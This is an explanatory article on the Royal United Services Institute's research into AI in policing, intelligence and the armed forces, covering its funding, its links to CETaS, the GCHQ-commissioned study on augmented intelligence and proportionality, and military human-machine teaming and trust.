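# RUSI's cyber and technology research on AI in defence and security

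## RUSI's technology research and its links to CETaS

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is an independent defence and security think tank and registered charity on Whitehall in London. It was founded in 1831 and has held a Royal Charter since 1860. Its staff publish research, run conferences and lectures, and train diplomats and military officers. Since about 2019 some of that research has dealt with artificial intelligence, first its use in policing and intelligence, and later its use in the armed forces and the security of the most advanced AI models. Several of the people who did the early work have since moved to, or worked with, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Outsiders easily confuse CETaS's output with RUSI's.

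RUSI gets most of its income from research grants and contracts. According to its *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025), research brought in 74% of its £16.6 million income in the year to March 2025. Total income was down 11% on the year before. Subscriptions and donations brought in about £1.6 million each. At the end of that year RUSI had 118 staff, 66 of them researchers. It had 132 staff a year earlier, before several projects ended and its open source intelligence team left to operate separately.

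RUSI says in its *Funding* statement that it takes no core government funding, meaning that no department pays a standing grant towards its general costs. Departments and companies do pay for particular projects, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has been one of these sponsors. RUSI also maintains that it picks its own topics. It can turn work down, but an institute that earns three-quarters of its income from research will struggle to keep up a subject nobody wants to fund. The trustees seem aware of this, since they count a fall in commissions among RUSI's main risks and plan to reduce research's share of income. RUSI also says in the statement that it "adopts no corporate view", so each paper carries its authors' conclusions, and RUSI authors can disagree with one another.

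### Who works on AI

Several departments at RUSI research AI in defence and security. The closest to a main department for the subject is the Cyber and Tech group, which studies cyber security and technology policy. RUSI's *Cyber and Tech* page lists four programmes: cyber strategy, cyber threats, cloud computing for national security, and disruptive technologies. The last of these covers AI, quantum computing, space and telecoms, with "AI as our principal focus", according to RUSI's *Disruptive Technologies* page. The programme draws on staff from across the institute. James Sullivan, who directs Cyber and Tech, and the research fellow Pia Hüsch belong to the group, but Noah Sylvia comes from Military Sciences and Tom Keatinge runs the Centre for Finance and Security.

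Military Sciences, the group that studies the use of armed force, also does its own work on AI. Sylvia's post there covers emerging technology and "C4ISR", short for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which is how a force sees what is happening and passes orders. RUSI's *Technology, Security and Intelligence* page lists another research stream, on technology, surveillance and intelligence policy, which includes work on AI in national security and on data ethics in policing. RUSI's research headings overlap and have changed over the years, so authors' names are a better guide to this research than programme titles.

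RUSI's first substantial AI studies came from another team, the Organised Crime and Policing group. RUSI's *Financial Statements* (2020) credit the group with a report on machine learning in policing and with starting a partnership with GCHQ on AI for national security. The cyber researchers spent that year on Huawei's role in British 5G networks and the risks of globalised technology supply. The work was probably divided this way because whether the police may run an algorithm over someone's records is a question of law and rights, and has little to do with securing networks.

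BAE Systems (2019) announced on 4 September that its cyber division, Applied Intelligence, would support a "newly formed" RUSI cyber security research programme for three years. Conrad Prince, RUSI's senior cyber adviser, listed the issues he thought needed more debate: how government and business should share responsibility for national cyber security, what to do about globalised technology, and how far democracies should use offensive cyber operations. His list did not include AI. Prince thanked the company for bringing "valuable expertise and capacity", but BAE Systems gave no figure for its contribution in the announcement. The company sells cyber security to governments and businesses, so it had a commercial stake in the policies under discussion. This is a reason to check who funded a given paper, though it is not evidence that BAE Systems influenced any findings.

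Ardi Janjeva, who had joined RUSI as a research fellow in organised crime and policing, "formally established the institute's Technology and National Security research programme", according to his Alan Turing Institute biography. The programme never became one of RUSI's main divisions, and it is not among the nine research groups listed in RUSI's *Financial Statements* (2022). Janjeva had left by the time RUSI's *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2023) described "emerging disruptive technologies" as a new strand of research and identified the effect of AI on military commanders as a subject of growing interest to NATO.

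Sullivan's group now has eight researchers below director level, along with programme managers and many outside fellows. Pia Hüsch leads its disruptive technologies research, according to her author biography on 38 North, a site about North Korea. The group also convenes taskforces, including one on how outside testers can safely get access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Its distinguished fellows include Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Fellows like these can get researchers a hearing in agencies that seldom talk to outsiders, but they also put RUSI socially close to the institutions it assesses.

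### From sponsor to select committee

A RUSI technology study usually starts with a sponsor, such as an agency, a company or a foundation. The researchers interview officials, company staff and academics, or bring them together in workshops, and keep individual contributions confidential. They publish a paper, then brief officials and sometimes give evidence to Parliament.

*The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security* (Janjeva, Harris and Byrne, 2022), published jointly by RUSI and CETaS, examines how the security agencies should use information that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, commercial satellite images and ship-tracking data. Between January and March 2022, the researchers held online interviews and focus groups with 34 people from government, law enforcement, industry, universities and civil society. They found most of these people through their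 institutions' existing contacts, and some through published literature or other participants' recommendations. They cite each interviewee by a code, with "HMG" for government and "IND" for industry.

The authors concluded that the agencies undervalued public information. They blamed a culture of trusting anything labelled "secret", weak methods for verifying open material, and too little spending on digital tools. They also said that if an investigator can find something with an ordinary search engine, the law requires doing so instead of using a more intrusive covert method.

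The main strength of this method is that anonymity gets serving officials to talk, but it also prevents anyone outside the project from checking what an interviewee meant or how many colleagues would agree. Interviewees were also recruited through existing contacts, and people who already know RUSI or the Turing are more likely to share their outlook. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledged that they could not examine the agencies' current capabilities in depth because the study was unclassified, and that they left a full assessment of the law out of scope. Their paper is good evidence of what informed practitioners thought in early 2022, but much weaker evidence of what the agencies could do.

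Much of what happens after RUSI publishes its research is not public. Its trustees describe regular "briefings and private publications to senior government officials", whose effect outsiders cannot judge. Evidence to Parliament is easier to follow because the committees publish transcripts. In the year to March 2023, for instance, RUSI's cyber researchers gave written and oral evidence on ransomware to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy.

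Hüsch has appeared at least twice on subjects related to AI. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records her as a witness on AI and diplomacy on 24 October 2023, alongside a former Swiss state secretary, an Oxford scholar of digital diplomacy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She introduced herself as an international lawyer by training who had specialised in cyber operations between states.

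Her second appearance was on 15 July 2025, at a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee session on science diplomacy (*Oral evidence*, 2025). MPs asked her about hostile states' interest in British research with both civilian and military uses, including AI and quantum technology. Hüsch argued that the rules wrongly leave academics to assess whether a foreign collaboration is risky, when the security agencies hold the information needed to do it. Academics can seek help from the Research Collaboration Advice Team in the science ministry, but she called it "fairly poorly staffed" and recommended giving it more resources. Asked whether research institutions were well protected against cyber-attack, she answered "No" and pointed to patchy university networks that run on ageing systems.

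The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that MPs could look into the advice team's resources. The recommendation was specific and checkable, which made it useful to a committee, but the evidence for it was limited. Hüsch relied largely on public warnings from MI5 and GCHQ, and she told the MPs that much about the threat was not publicly known. When Onwurah asked what had happened to a government consultation on research security, Hüsch said she did not know the latest position and declined to guess.

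RUSI's own claims of influence need more caution than the transcripts do. In their 2021–22 report, the trustees noted that the government's National Cyber Strategy 2022 centred on a "whole-of-society" approach, which a RUSI paper had recommended. The two do match, but this does not establish that the paper caused the policy, and a charity reporting its achievements has a clear incentive to present them together.

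### The connection with CETaS

CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute, not RUSI. A handful of people and two joint projects link it to RUSI, and nearly all of these links date from 2021 to 2022.

Alexander Babuta was the lead researcher on RUSI's GCHQ-sponsored AI project in 2019–20. He left in February 2021 to become AI Futures Lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, according to RUSI's *Alexander Babuta* page. He then moved to the Turing, where DGI's conference biography, *Alexander Babuta*, lists him as theme lead for national security and technology policy. He later became director of CETaS.

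The Turing launched CETaS in June 2022. techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022) reported on 8 June that the new centre had released the open source intelligence paper with RUSI at the same time. RUSI published the paper, one of CETaS's first publications, as a RUSI Occasional Paper dated 7 June. Janjeva, the paper's first-named author, joined the Turing in July.

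The other joint project concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which are techniques for getting answers from data while exposing as little of it as possible. One such technique lets two organisations find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the other names to each other. George Balston led this work. According to RUSI's *George Balston* page, he was deputy programme director for defence and security at the Turing, had earlier worked in government as a data scientist, and was an associate fellow at RUSI. The Cyber and Tech page no longer lists him among the fellows.

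The Turing published the project's report, *Implications of Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies for UK Surveillance Policy*, in 2022. Balston, Oswald and colleagues (2022) had consulted the intelligence agencies, academic experts and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers. They thought the technologies showed promise for requesting and acquiring data, training machine learning systems securely, and sharing data outside live operations. In their view, the technologies might let agencies do the same work with less intrusion, provided an agency could explain in each case why it was using one. They also warned against adopting the tools before trust in them had developed, because an agency could lose its understanding of how an analysis reached its result. Their abstract names no civil liberties group among those consulted,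 which is a notable gap in a study of surveillance policy because such groups are the likeliest to ask whether less intrusive searches would simply lead to more searching.

Marion Oswald, the second author, is a senior associate fellow at RUSI, and Computer Weekly has described her as a senior visiting fellow at CETaS. She and Balston also served together on the Royal Society's working group on the same technologies. Britain has a small circle of specialists in AI, surveillance law and intelligence, so a RUSI paper and a CETaS paper may agree because the same few people worked on both.

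Janjeva and colleagues wrote that CETaS had "partnered" with RUSI's technology programme, but they were describing a single study. There appears to be no public record of a standing agreement between the two bodies. Digital Catapult, which promotes new technology in industry, has announced a broader partnership with RUSI on defence and security innovation.

Changes at the Alan Turing Institute have since altered CETaS's position. In summer 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, wrote to the institute pressing it to focus on defence and national security. Meanwhile, staff complained to the Charity Commission about governance and internal culture, and the regulator opened a compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure that September. According to Times Higher Education's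 *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025), the new direction was a marked shift for an institute that had also worked on health and the environment.

The change could both help and hurt CETaS. The centre belongs to the part of the Turing that ministers want to expand, but it does policy research, which may be less welcome. *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, in Times Higher Education, describes a staff meeting at which managers allegedly told employees that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. CETaS has nevertheless continued its work. *CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026), published in January, forecasts technology trends, drawing on the centre's quarterly meetings with government and industry. The Turing was still recruiting for CETaS in August. It is unclear who directs the centre at the end of 2026.

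The Alan Turing Institute, which hosts CETaS, also has a new centre for applying AI in defence. In July 2026 it advertised a permanent post there at £66,000 to £78,000. A month later it advertised a fixed-term CETaS job at £45,000 to £50,000. Two vacancies at different levels are only slight evidence of priorities, but they are consistent with the government's wish for the institute to focus more on building defence AI than on studying the policy around it.

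## AI for police and intelligence agencies

In February 2020 Alexander Babuta and Marion Oswald published *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, a RUSI paper on the algorithms that police forces use to forecast demand, estimate who will reoffend and choose which crimes to pursue. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had commissioned it for a review of algorithmic bias. The research drew on interviews, focus groups and roundtables with 69 people, including senior police officers, officials, legal experts, academics and representatives of civil society organisations.

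The authors found that forces often developed these tools without good evidence that they worked or justified their cost, as Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020) reported. They also found too little evidence to judge whether the tools were racially biased in practice, and could not say whether American findings of bias applied in Britain. Every officer they interviewed gave austerity as the main reason for developing new data tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Police algorithms need national guidance ‘as a matter of urgency’*. This raised a legal difficulty because the police must show that an intrusion on privacy is necessary, and a tool is arguably unnecessary if a better-funded force could solve the same problem using less personal data.

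Babuta and Oswald recommended that police forces assess each project's legal basis, accuracy and risk of discrimination before starting it. They also proposed that police chiefs and the Home Office write national guidelines, that the inspectorate check whether forces follow them, and that a national group keep a catalogue of every algorithm that informs operational decisions. Under their proposals, software suppliers could not use intellectual property rights to block scrutiny. The police chiefs' lead on information management welcomed the paper and promised to consider its recommendations. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *What next for police technology and ethics* (2020) linked the recommendations to the centre's review of bias. RUSI later reported that the finished review incorporated the research.

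The paper came out alongside a RUSI lecture by Cressida Dick, then Metropolitan Police Commissioner, who said she preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two months later, a study for GCHQ centred on the same idea.

### The study for GCHQ

GCHQ commissioned *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) to provide independent evidence for future policy. The researchers drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people from the intelligence agencies, other parts of government, the police, the armed forces, companies, universities and civil society. They do not say how many took part. They omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with project partners, and state that this did not influence the findings. Readers cannot check this because the researchers do not mark where they made the changes.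 The paper is therefore a poor guide to what the agencies were doing with AI in 2020. Its legal and statistical arguments are easier to assess because they rest largely on published material.

The paper identified three broad uses of AI. The least contentious was administration, including personnel, accounts, logistics and the paperwork of legal compliance. AI could also help overseers. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, had proposed software that would search an agency's log files for signs that staff had misused a database.

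In cyber security, AI can learn what normal network traffic looks like and respond to anything unusual, including malware that nobody has catalogued. It can also keep checking that the user is the person who logged in by tracking how they use the mouse or construct sentences.

The third use, intelligence analysis, raised most of the hard questions. Some of it is transcription, translation and image recognition, which would save analysts hours of listening and watching and could shield them from scenes of abuse. AI could also help filter bulk data, the large datasets that agencies hold mostly about people of no intelligence interest. GCHQ already used automated filters and queries to decide which intercepted communications its analysts should examine, so this would extend an existing process. The authors were much warier of behavioural analytics, the use of algorithms on data about individuals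 to draw conclusions about them or predict their behaviour. An agency might use it to look for a disloyal employee, a potential informant or a future terrorist.

### Predicting terrorists

After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and counterterrorism police proposed a "step change" in their use of data. Lord Anderson, who reviewed their progress in 2019, concluded that behavioural analytics was "here to stay" and might uncover previously unknown suspects.

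Babuta and colleagues thought it neither feasible nor desirable to build systems that predict an individual's behaviour. Terrorist violence is rare, so a statistical model has few past cases to learn from. Perpetrators also differ widely in background, behaviour, motive and what finally led them to violence, so they share no consistent profile that a model could detect. A model may also exclude a detail that matters in the current case because it was not statistically significant in earlier ones.

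Human judgement may be even less accurate than statistical prediction. The paper acknowledges that studies since the 1950s have found that statistical forecasts usually beat unstructured professional opinion in many fields. But it argues that average accuracy can mislead when the question is about one person, and that assessments of violence risk work better when they leave room for professional judgement. It also cites a large collaboration in which researchers applied machine learning to rich data on people's lives and only slightly outperformed a simple benchmark. Neither finding is about terrorists, so they support the argument only indirectly. A 2011 review by John Monahan provides more direct evidence, concluding that research had largely failed to find valid risk factors for terrorism beyond trivial ones.

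Attackers are also so rare that even a very accurate test would flag mostly innocent people. To take a made-up example (not RUSI's), suppose that 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning attacks, and that a test flags 99% of attackers (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be an attacker. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would still leave about 10,000 innocent people flagged, and the study gives no evidence that any real test of terrorist intent is this accurate.

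### Augmented intelligence

The paper proposed augmented intelligence as an alternative, in which software gathers information from several sources and flags significant items, and a human analyst makes the judgement. The analyst can weigh context that the model lacks and treat its output as one source among several, and someone remains accountable for the decision. The paper illustrated the idea with a long quotation from an article by Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and so has a commercial interest in this division of labour.

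Augmented intelligence reduces the problem of false alarms but does not remove it. Software that flags items for review still has to predict which ones matter, and in the example above the analysts would be given a list of 100,000 names. The software should work better within an existing investigation, where there are fewer people to consider and already some reason to suspect them. The authors also recognised that analysts may come to defer to the software, which would make the decision automatic in practice. They wanted systems to show margins of error in a form that people without technical training could understand and question.

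### Whether machine analysis intrudes less

Babuta and colleagues found that experts disagreed about how much automated searches intrude on privacy. If software searches a million messages and an analyst reads only ten, the agency may have intruded on the privacy of ten people or of many more.

One side argues that AI protects privacy because humans read fewer people's messages, and better targeting makes them less likely to read the wrong ones. The government took a related position in a 2019 High Court case brought by the civil liberties group Liberty. It accepted that obtaining and keeping data interferes with privacy, but argued there is no "meaningful" intrusion until someone selects the data for examination.

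Liberty called this argument "dangerous and artificial". It holds that the state intrudes when it collects, stores and processes the data, regardless of who or what reads it. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that collecting and retaining personal data can infringe the right to private life even if no human looks at it. The researcher Ronja Kniep argues that if automatic collection is already a violation, algorithmic analysis that goes beyond a keyword search must be a greater one, since it can reveal more.

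Replacing human readers with software probably spares people some intrusion if an agency examines the same amount of data as before. But because AI makes analysis cheaper, the agency may start processing material it previously lacked the staff or technology to examine. Several systems working together may also reveal more about a person than any of them would alone. The paper concluded that nobody should assume automated analysis is less intrusive, but that it could be the more proportionate choice if it identified threats more effectively. This seems right, but it means an agency would need to record how much data its software processes as well as how much its analysts read.

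### Bulk data and the proportionality test

UK law requires an intrusion on a right such as privacy to be proportionate, meaning that its aim must justify it and it must go no further than necessary. The Supreme Court set out a four-stage test for proportionality in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury in 2013. Babuta and colleagues recommended using the test to assess new uses of AI.

Consider an invented case. An agency has lawfully obtained several years of travel records in bulk, and its analysts use them to look up existing suspects. It now wants to run a model over all the records to find unknown travellers whose journeys resemble those of past foreign agents. The court's four questions would apply as follows:

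1. **Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?** Detecting foreign agents almost certainly is.
2. **Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?** This depends on whether the model works. The agency would need test results showing that foreign agents' journeys really do differ from other people's.
3. **Could a less intrusive measure do the job without unacceptably compromising the aim?** Looking up named suspects is less intrusive but cannot find unknown ones. In the Liberty case, the court accepted that some pattern analysis has no practicable alternative to bulk personal datasets. The agency might still be able to use fewer years of records.
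4. **Is there a fair balance between individual rights and the community's interests?** This depends on how many innocent travellers the model flags and what happens to them. A discreet second look by an analyst is much less serious than an airport interrogation.

When the agency first obtained the records, it had to justify using them to look up suspects. The model changes the answers to the last three questions, although the agency has collected nothing new. The authors warned that authorisation focused on collecting data, so a new method of analysis could escape the scrutiny that the original collection received. In 2018, technical advisers to the oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), had similarly said that the intrusion from holding data depends on what other data an agency can combine with it, and needs constant reassessment.

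Some safeguards did apply after collection. GCHQ analysts had to explain in writing why each query of bulk data was necessary and proportionate, and IPCO's inspectors found that these explanations met the required standard. But a justification for one query is poorly suited to a model that scans a whole dataset, and the agency writes it itself. The paper recommended that agencies reassess proportionality whenever they applied AI to old data, but through internal processes under the existing oversight regime. This was a cautious remedy, given that IPCO had reprimanded MI5 for "unlawful" handling of personal data in June 2019, although by October the inspectors were praising MI5's response.

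An attacker can sometimes recover information about a model's training data, or work out whether it included a particular person's records. Some legal scholars therefore argue that a model can itself count as personal data, in which case an agency that deleted a dataset but kept the model trained on it might not have deleted all the personal data. Others reply that the model contains only numerical correlations, and that it would take a skilled person to identify anyone from them. The authors did not settle the matter, but they noted that agencies would run their models in secure environments, where such attacks are less likely.

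In 2024, after the study, Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act and created a lighter regime for bulk personal datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. An agency decides whether a dataset qualifies based mainly on the nature of the data and how public it already is. The concern raised in the study still applies, because AI may draw sensitive conclusions from records that are harmless on their own.

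### GCHQ's ethics paper

GCHQ set out its own position in February 2021 in *Pioneering a New National Security*. The paper acknowledges that GCHQ funded the RUSI study, and cites it when adopting augmented intelligence as the model for the agency's own systems. GCHQ also shares the researchers' doubts about predicting individual behaviour, saying that AI could suggest patterns but was not yet reliable enough to make independent decisions based on them. Northumbria University lists the citation as an impact of Oswald's research in *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*.

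On proportionality, GCHQ said it assessed intrusion both when it considered using operational data to train or test AI and when it applied the software to operational datasets. It made these assessments available for IPCO to audit. This closely matches what the study recommended, though the assessments remain internal and IPCO sees them only afterwards.

It is harder to tell how much the study changed GCHQ's thinking. GCHQ officials had written in a 2019 article that the agency would embrace AI "but not as a Black Box". The researchers also interviewed people from the agencies before recommending an approach that GCHQ then adopted. The study may have persuaded GCHQ, or it may have given outside endorsement to a policy already taking shape.

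### AI in intelligence assessment

GCHQ later returned to the subject with CETaS. It and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers and senior officials, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how analysts should tell decision-makers about intelligence that AI helped to produce. Babuta was one of the four authors, and the report repeats the 2020 study's priorities for augmented intelligence, so it is not independent of that study. The report discloses that another author, Richard Carter, runs a company that specialises in human-machine teaming.

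The researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using invented results from a plausible machine learning system. The exercise gave them evidence the 2020 study lacked, because they could watch officials react to AI as well as ask them what they would do.

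The officials scrutinised the AI results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them, and they wanted confirmation from sources that a human could interpret. Those with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one official without it said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The exercise suggested that a warning is of little use to someone who does not know how to interpret it. But it used one scenario and 16 people who knew that researchers were watching, so it cannot show how ministers would behave in a real crisis.

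Hughes and colleagues also argued that an analyst who refuses to use AI may breach British intelligence standards, which require assessments to be comprehensive, by missing patterns in data too large for people to read. But AI can also narrow a search if it keeps looking where it has found something before.

The report makes six recommendations:

- The government's head of profession for intelligence assessment should issue guidance on when to disclose the use of AI and how to describe its uncertainty.
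- Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request.
- The Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should receive basic training in AI.
- Experts should offer short briefings before high-stakes decisions that rely on AI.
- The government should accredit AI systems used in intelligence analysis, which at the time had no agreed minimum technical standards.

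The paper also proposes that analysts simplify a model's test results by reducing them to two measures, accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. Busy readers would welcome this, but it could hide how often a model's flags are wrong when it looks for something rare. The imaginary terrorist test described earlier is 99% accurate and could stay so every year, yet almost everyone it flags is innocent. Analysts would also need to know the test's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. The paper includes precision among the measures analysts should see, and it would be safer to keep it in the final report as well.

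Hughes and colleagues did not address whether agencies may use AI-derived intelligence to justify an investigation or apply for a warrant, leaving the question to future research. It may be the most important question for the people whose data the agencies hold.

### How the 2020 judgements have aged

Babuta and colleagues wrote that general AI, meaning a machine with the reasoning and adaptability of a human brain, was widely thought to be "many decades away", if it was possible at all. This now looks far too confident, as does GCHQ's 2021 description of computers with general intelligence as "the stuff of science fiction". Babuta and colleagues' examples of rapid progress included GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write coherent paragraphs and do basic reading comprehension. Today's general-purpose models write software, analyse images and work through research problems, often with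 little supervision. People still disagree about whether to call these models general AI, but they no longer fit the paper's description of all existing AI as "narrow", or trained for one tightly defined task.

The claim in RUSI's 2020 paper that none of the uses it identified could replace human judgement has held up better, but only in part. It was already doubtful for cyber security, since the same paper said that attacks require a faster response than human decision-making allows. GCHQ conceded the point a year later, observing that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a person's approval before blocking an attack. It is now also hard to argue that a human must make every judgement in translating, summarising and sifting documents.

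The case against trying to predict who will become a terrorist is stronger, because it depends less on how capable the software is. Even a better model would have few past attackers to learn from, and a small error rate would still produce many false alarms across a large population. Lost context is now somewhat less of a concern, because modern language models can read case notes and messages that older statistical tools would have reduced to a few variables. But the models can still misread this material, and agencies must still be able to explain why they acted against someone.

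Language models also make human review harder to define. An analyst who reads a model's summary of 5,000 messages is reviewing the model's account of them and may never see a message it left out. One official told Hughes and colleagues that language models need to cite their sources accurately so that analysts can verify the information. Accurate citations would help an analyst catch a false statement in the summary, but finding an omission would mean going back to the messages.

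## AI in the armed forces

RUSI's researchers recommended augmented intelligence for intelligence agencies, but it is harder to apply in combat, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond and a mistake can kill people. RUSI authors writing about the armed forces have asked how soldiers and machines should share work, and what a commander needs to know before relying on a machine.

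### Human-machine teaming

RUSI ran a project on AI in the armed forces with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit that recommends ways to strengthen US competitiveness in AI and other technologies. When SCSP launched the project in November 2022, SCSP's chief executive called technology the centre of a competition with China that "we must win". Over the next three months, the two organisations ran three workshops, each held simultaneously in London and Washington. Participants discussed which capabilities British and American forces could field by 2030, what the forces would need to adopt them, and how the defence ministries should go about it.

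*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) is a guide for policymakers based on the discussions, supplemented by published research and conversations with experts. Two of its six authors came from RUSI and four from SCSP. The guide omits how many people attended the discussions and where they disagreed, so readers cannot tell how much support any recommendation had.

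The guide defines human-machine teaming as a military process with a feedback loop between person and machine that changes the behaviour of both. A drone that classifies targets qualifies because the operator sets its rules of engagement and may change the next order based on what it reports. An artillery gun does not qualify, because it does what its crew expects and gives them no new information. Teaming differs from full autonomy, in which people only design the system and switch it on, but the authors think it could be a stepping stone to greater autonomy.

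Kaushal and colleagues argue for teaming largely because of China. In the Cold War, the West could offset Soviet numbers with better technology, but they doubt this would work against a country with comparable research and more industrial capacity, fighting close to home. They want large numbers of cheaper machines that could absorb losses and overwhelm Chinese defences, though the machines would not be disposable. They compare them to the Sherman tank, of which the British lost 2,700 on the Western Front in the Second World War. A modern army could not sustain that rate of loss among its few expensive tanks.

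They also argue that risking machines instead of soldiers would strengthen deterrence, because an enemy could no longer expect casualties to drive Western forces out. But lower casualties could make leaders more willing to use force. The guide presents a greater appetite for risk mostly as an advantage, which is a gap in advice for the people who would decide whether to use force.

Kaushal and colleagues recommend five priorities: planning and decision tools, low-cost sensors and attack drones, uncrewed resupply, deception, and software that predicts when equipment will need repair. They would begin with command and surveillance, where machines support existing units, and leave lethal expendable machines for later. They also want defence ministries to set an expected failure rate for some programmes and reward managers who take reasonable risks. They say even flying a drone over the army's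 Salisbury Plain training ground currently requires an elaborate permissions process.

Breaking Defense's *Transforming the military for the AI age requires ‘a certain ruthlessness’* (2024) presented the guide as a call for rapid change from the top, but the guide also recommends gradual change where the value of a technology is unclear. It notes that reformers won over battleship admirals by presenting aircraft as spotters for their guns.

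Kaushal and colleagues expect human-machine teaming to help Western forces manoeuvre. *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a RUSI commentary, predicts instead that these teams will favour strong positions that the enemy must take heavy losses to attack. Its reasoning is that manoeuvre depends on judging what will break an opponent's will, which AI cannot do. The prediction does not quite follow, because a commander could judge the enemy's will and leave the machines to scout and carry supplies, which is how Kaushal and colleagues would divide the work.

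### What a commander has to trust

Balis and O’Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, looked at the person in charge. They drew on published research and on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry. By trust they mean that a person has certain expectations of how a system will behave, without supposing that it has motives. They identify five things that people must be able to trust:

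- The decision to use AI for the task. The public, the organisation and the individual user all have to accept it, and lethal uses face the most resistance.
- The data. Defence organisations classify and store their own data inconsistently, and enemies will plant false information.
- The process that turns data into an answer, including the work of the people around the software.
- The output. AI can help locate an enemy's forces, but it cannot reliably establish what the enemy intends.
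- The wider organisation, including the structure of headquarters and who has the authority to decide.

Balis and O'Neill say that trust in each of the five multiplies, so zero trust in one means zero overall. They offer no scale for measuring trust, so the multiplication is more an illustration than a formula. Taken literally, it would be demanding, since 90% trust in each of the five would give only 59% overall.

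Trust in a process can come from trust in the people behind it. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its paratroopers lost confidence in them. The army restored that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. Building trust this way will be harder with advanced AI, whose developers may be far away and unable to explain a particular answer. An AI system can also give a convincing explanation that is false. Balis and O'Neill think rigorous testing may sometimes be enough without an explanation, though they concede that nobody has a satisfactory way to test a system that keeps learning.

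The paper warns against too much trust in AI as well as too little, because familiarity with a system can make people less watchful. One remedy it suggests is to keep checking that a system deserves trust, much as engineers keep checking that an aircraft is fit to fly. Commanders would need to understand probability and know when to challenge the software. The paper cites anecdotal evidence that majors chosen for the British staff college are often in the bottom quarter for numeracy.

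The structure of headquarters may be the hardest thing to change when armed forces adopt AI. One British brigade used automation to complete parts of its planning ten times faster. But the UK's Standing Joint Force Headquarters, which had reorganised around four broad functions, went back to the traditional staff branches. An exercise in 2021 using AI tools then exposed weaknesses in the traditional structure.

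O'Neill was RUSI's director of military sciences, and Balis led work on training and mission rehearsal at QinetiQ, a defence technology company. Their paper recommends more simulation and exercises. The advice is reasonable, but QinetiQ had a commercial interest in it.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose that a British brigade is looking for enemy rocket launchers (an invented case). A person or a machine could act at every step.

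| Step | What a machine could do | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Scan the area and filter out false alarms | Choose where to look and for what |
| Identify | Label an object as a launcher, with a confidence score | Compare the image with other intelligence |
| Decide | Rank the targets and suggest a weapon | Judge whether a strike is lawful and worth the risk to civilians |
| Strike | Send the order to a suitable gun, or guide a drone to the target | Approve the strike or call it off |
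| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Decide whether to fire again, and whether the software was right |

Kaushal and colleagues describe Ukraine's GIS Arta software, which already distributes requests for artillery fire among several guns much faster than older methods.

An officer is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for approval, and "on the loop" if it proceeds unless someone stops it, as with many missile defences. Either way, the officer may have less control than the table suggests, because the software has already selected what the officer sees. Balis and O'Neill ask whether approving a strike on this basis involves any more human agency than letting the machine carry it out.

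Adding a person does not guarantee safety either. After an American Patriot missile shot down a friendly aircraft, the US put people back into part of the process, and a Patriot later shot down another. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an alleged failure in the Iran war, in which an algorithm used out-of-date data to pick a school as a target for a US strike and the people overseeing it missed the error. A human check is much more useful when the person has time to make it and has information that did not come through the same software.

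RUSI authors differ on how much to rely on human control. Kaushal and colleagues call "meaningful human control" critical, but say the right degree of autonomy depends on the mission. Balis and O'Neill think that insisting on such control is no longer enough to win trust, and would put more effort into training and reorganisation. They deliberately leave legal and ethical questions aside. Neither group lists the decisions a machine must never make, and a commander would need that list before using the table above.

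### Payne on adoption and general AI

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London and a RUSI senior associate fellow, wrote RUSI's *AI Technologies and National Security* (2025), a short briefing on the risks and opportunities for Britain. He is also a specialist adviser on AI to Parliament's Defence Committee. The briefing is an overview and presents no new research.

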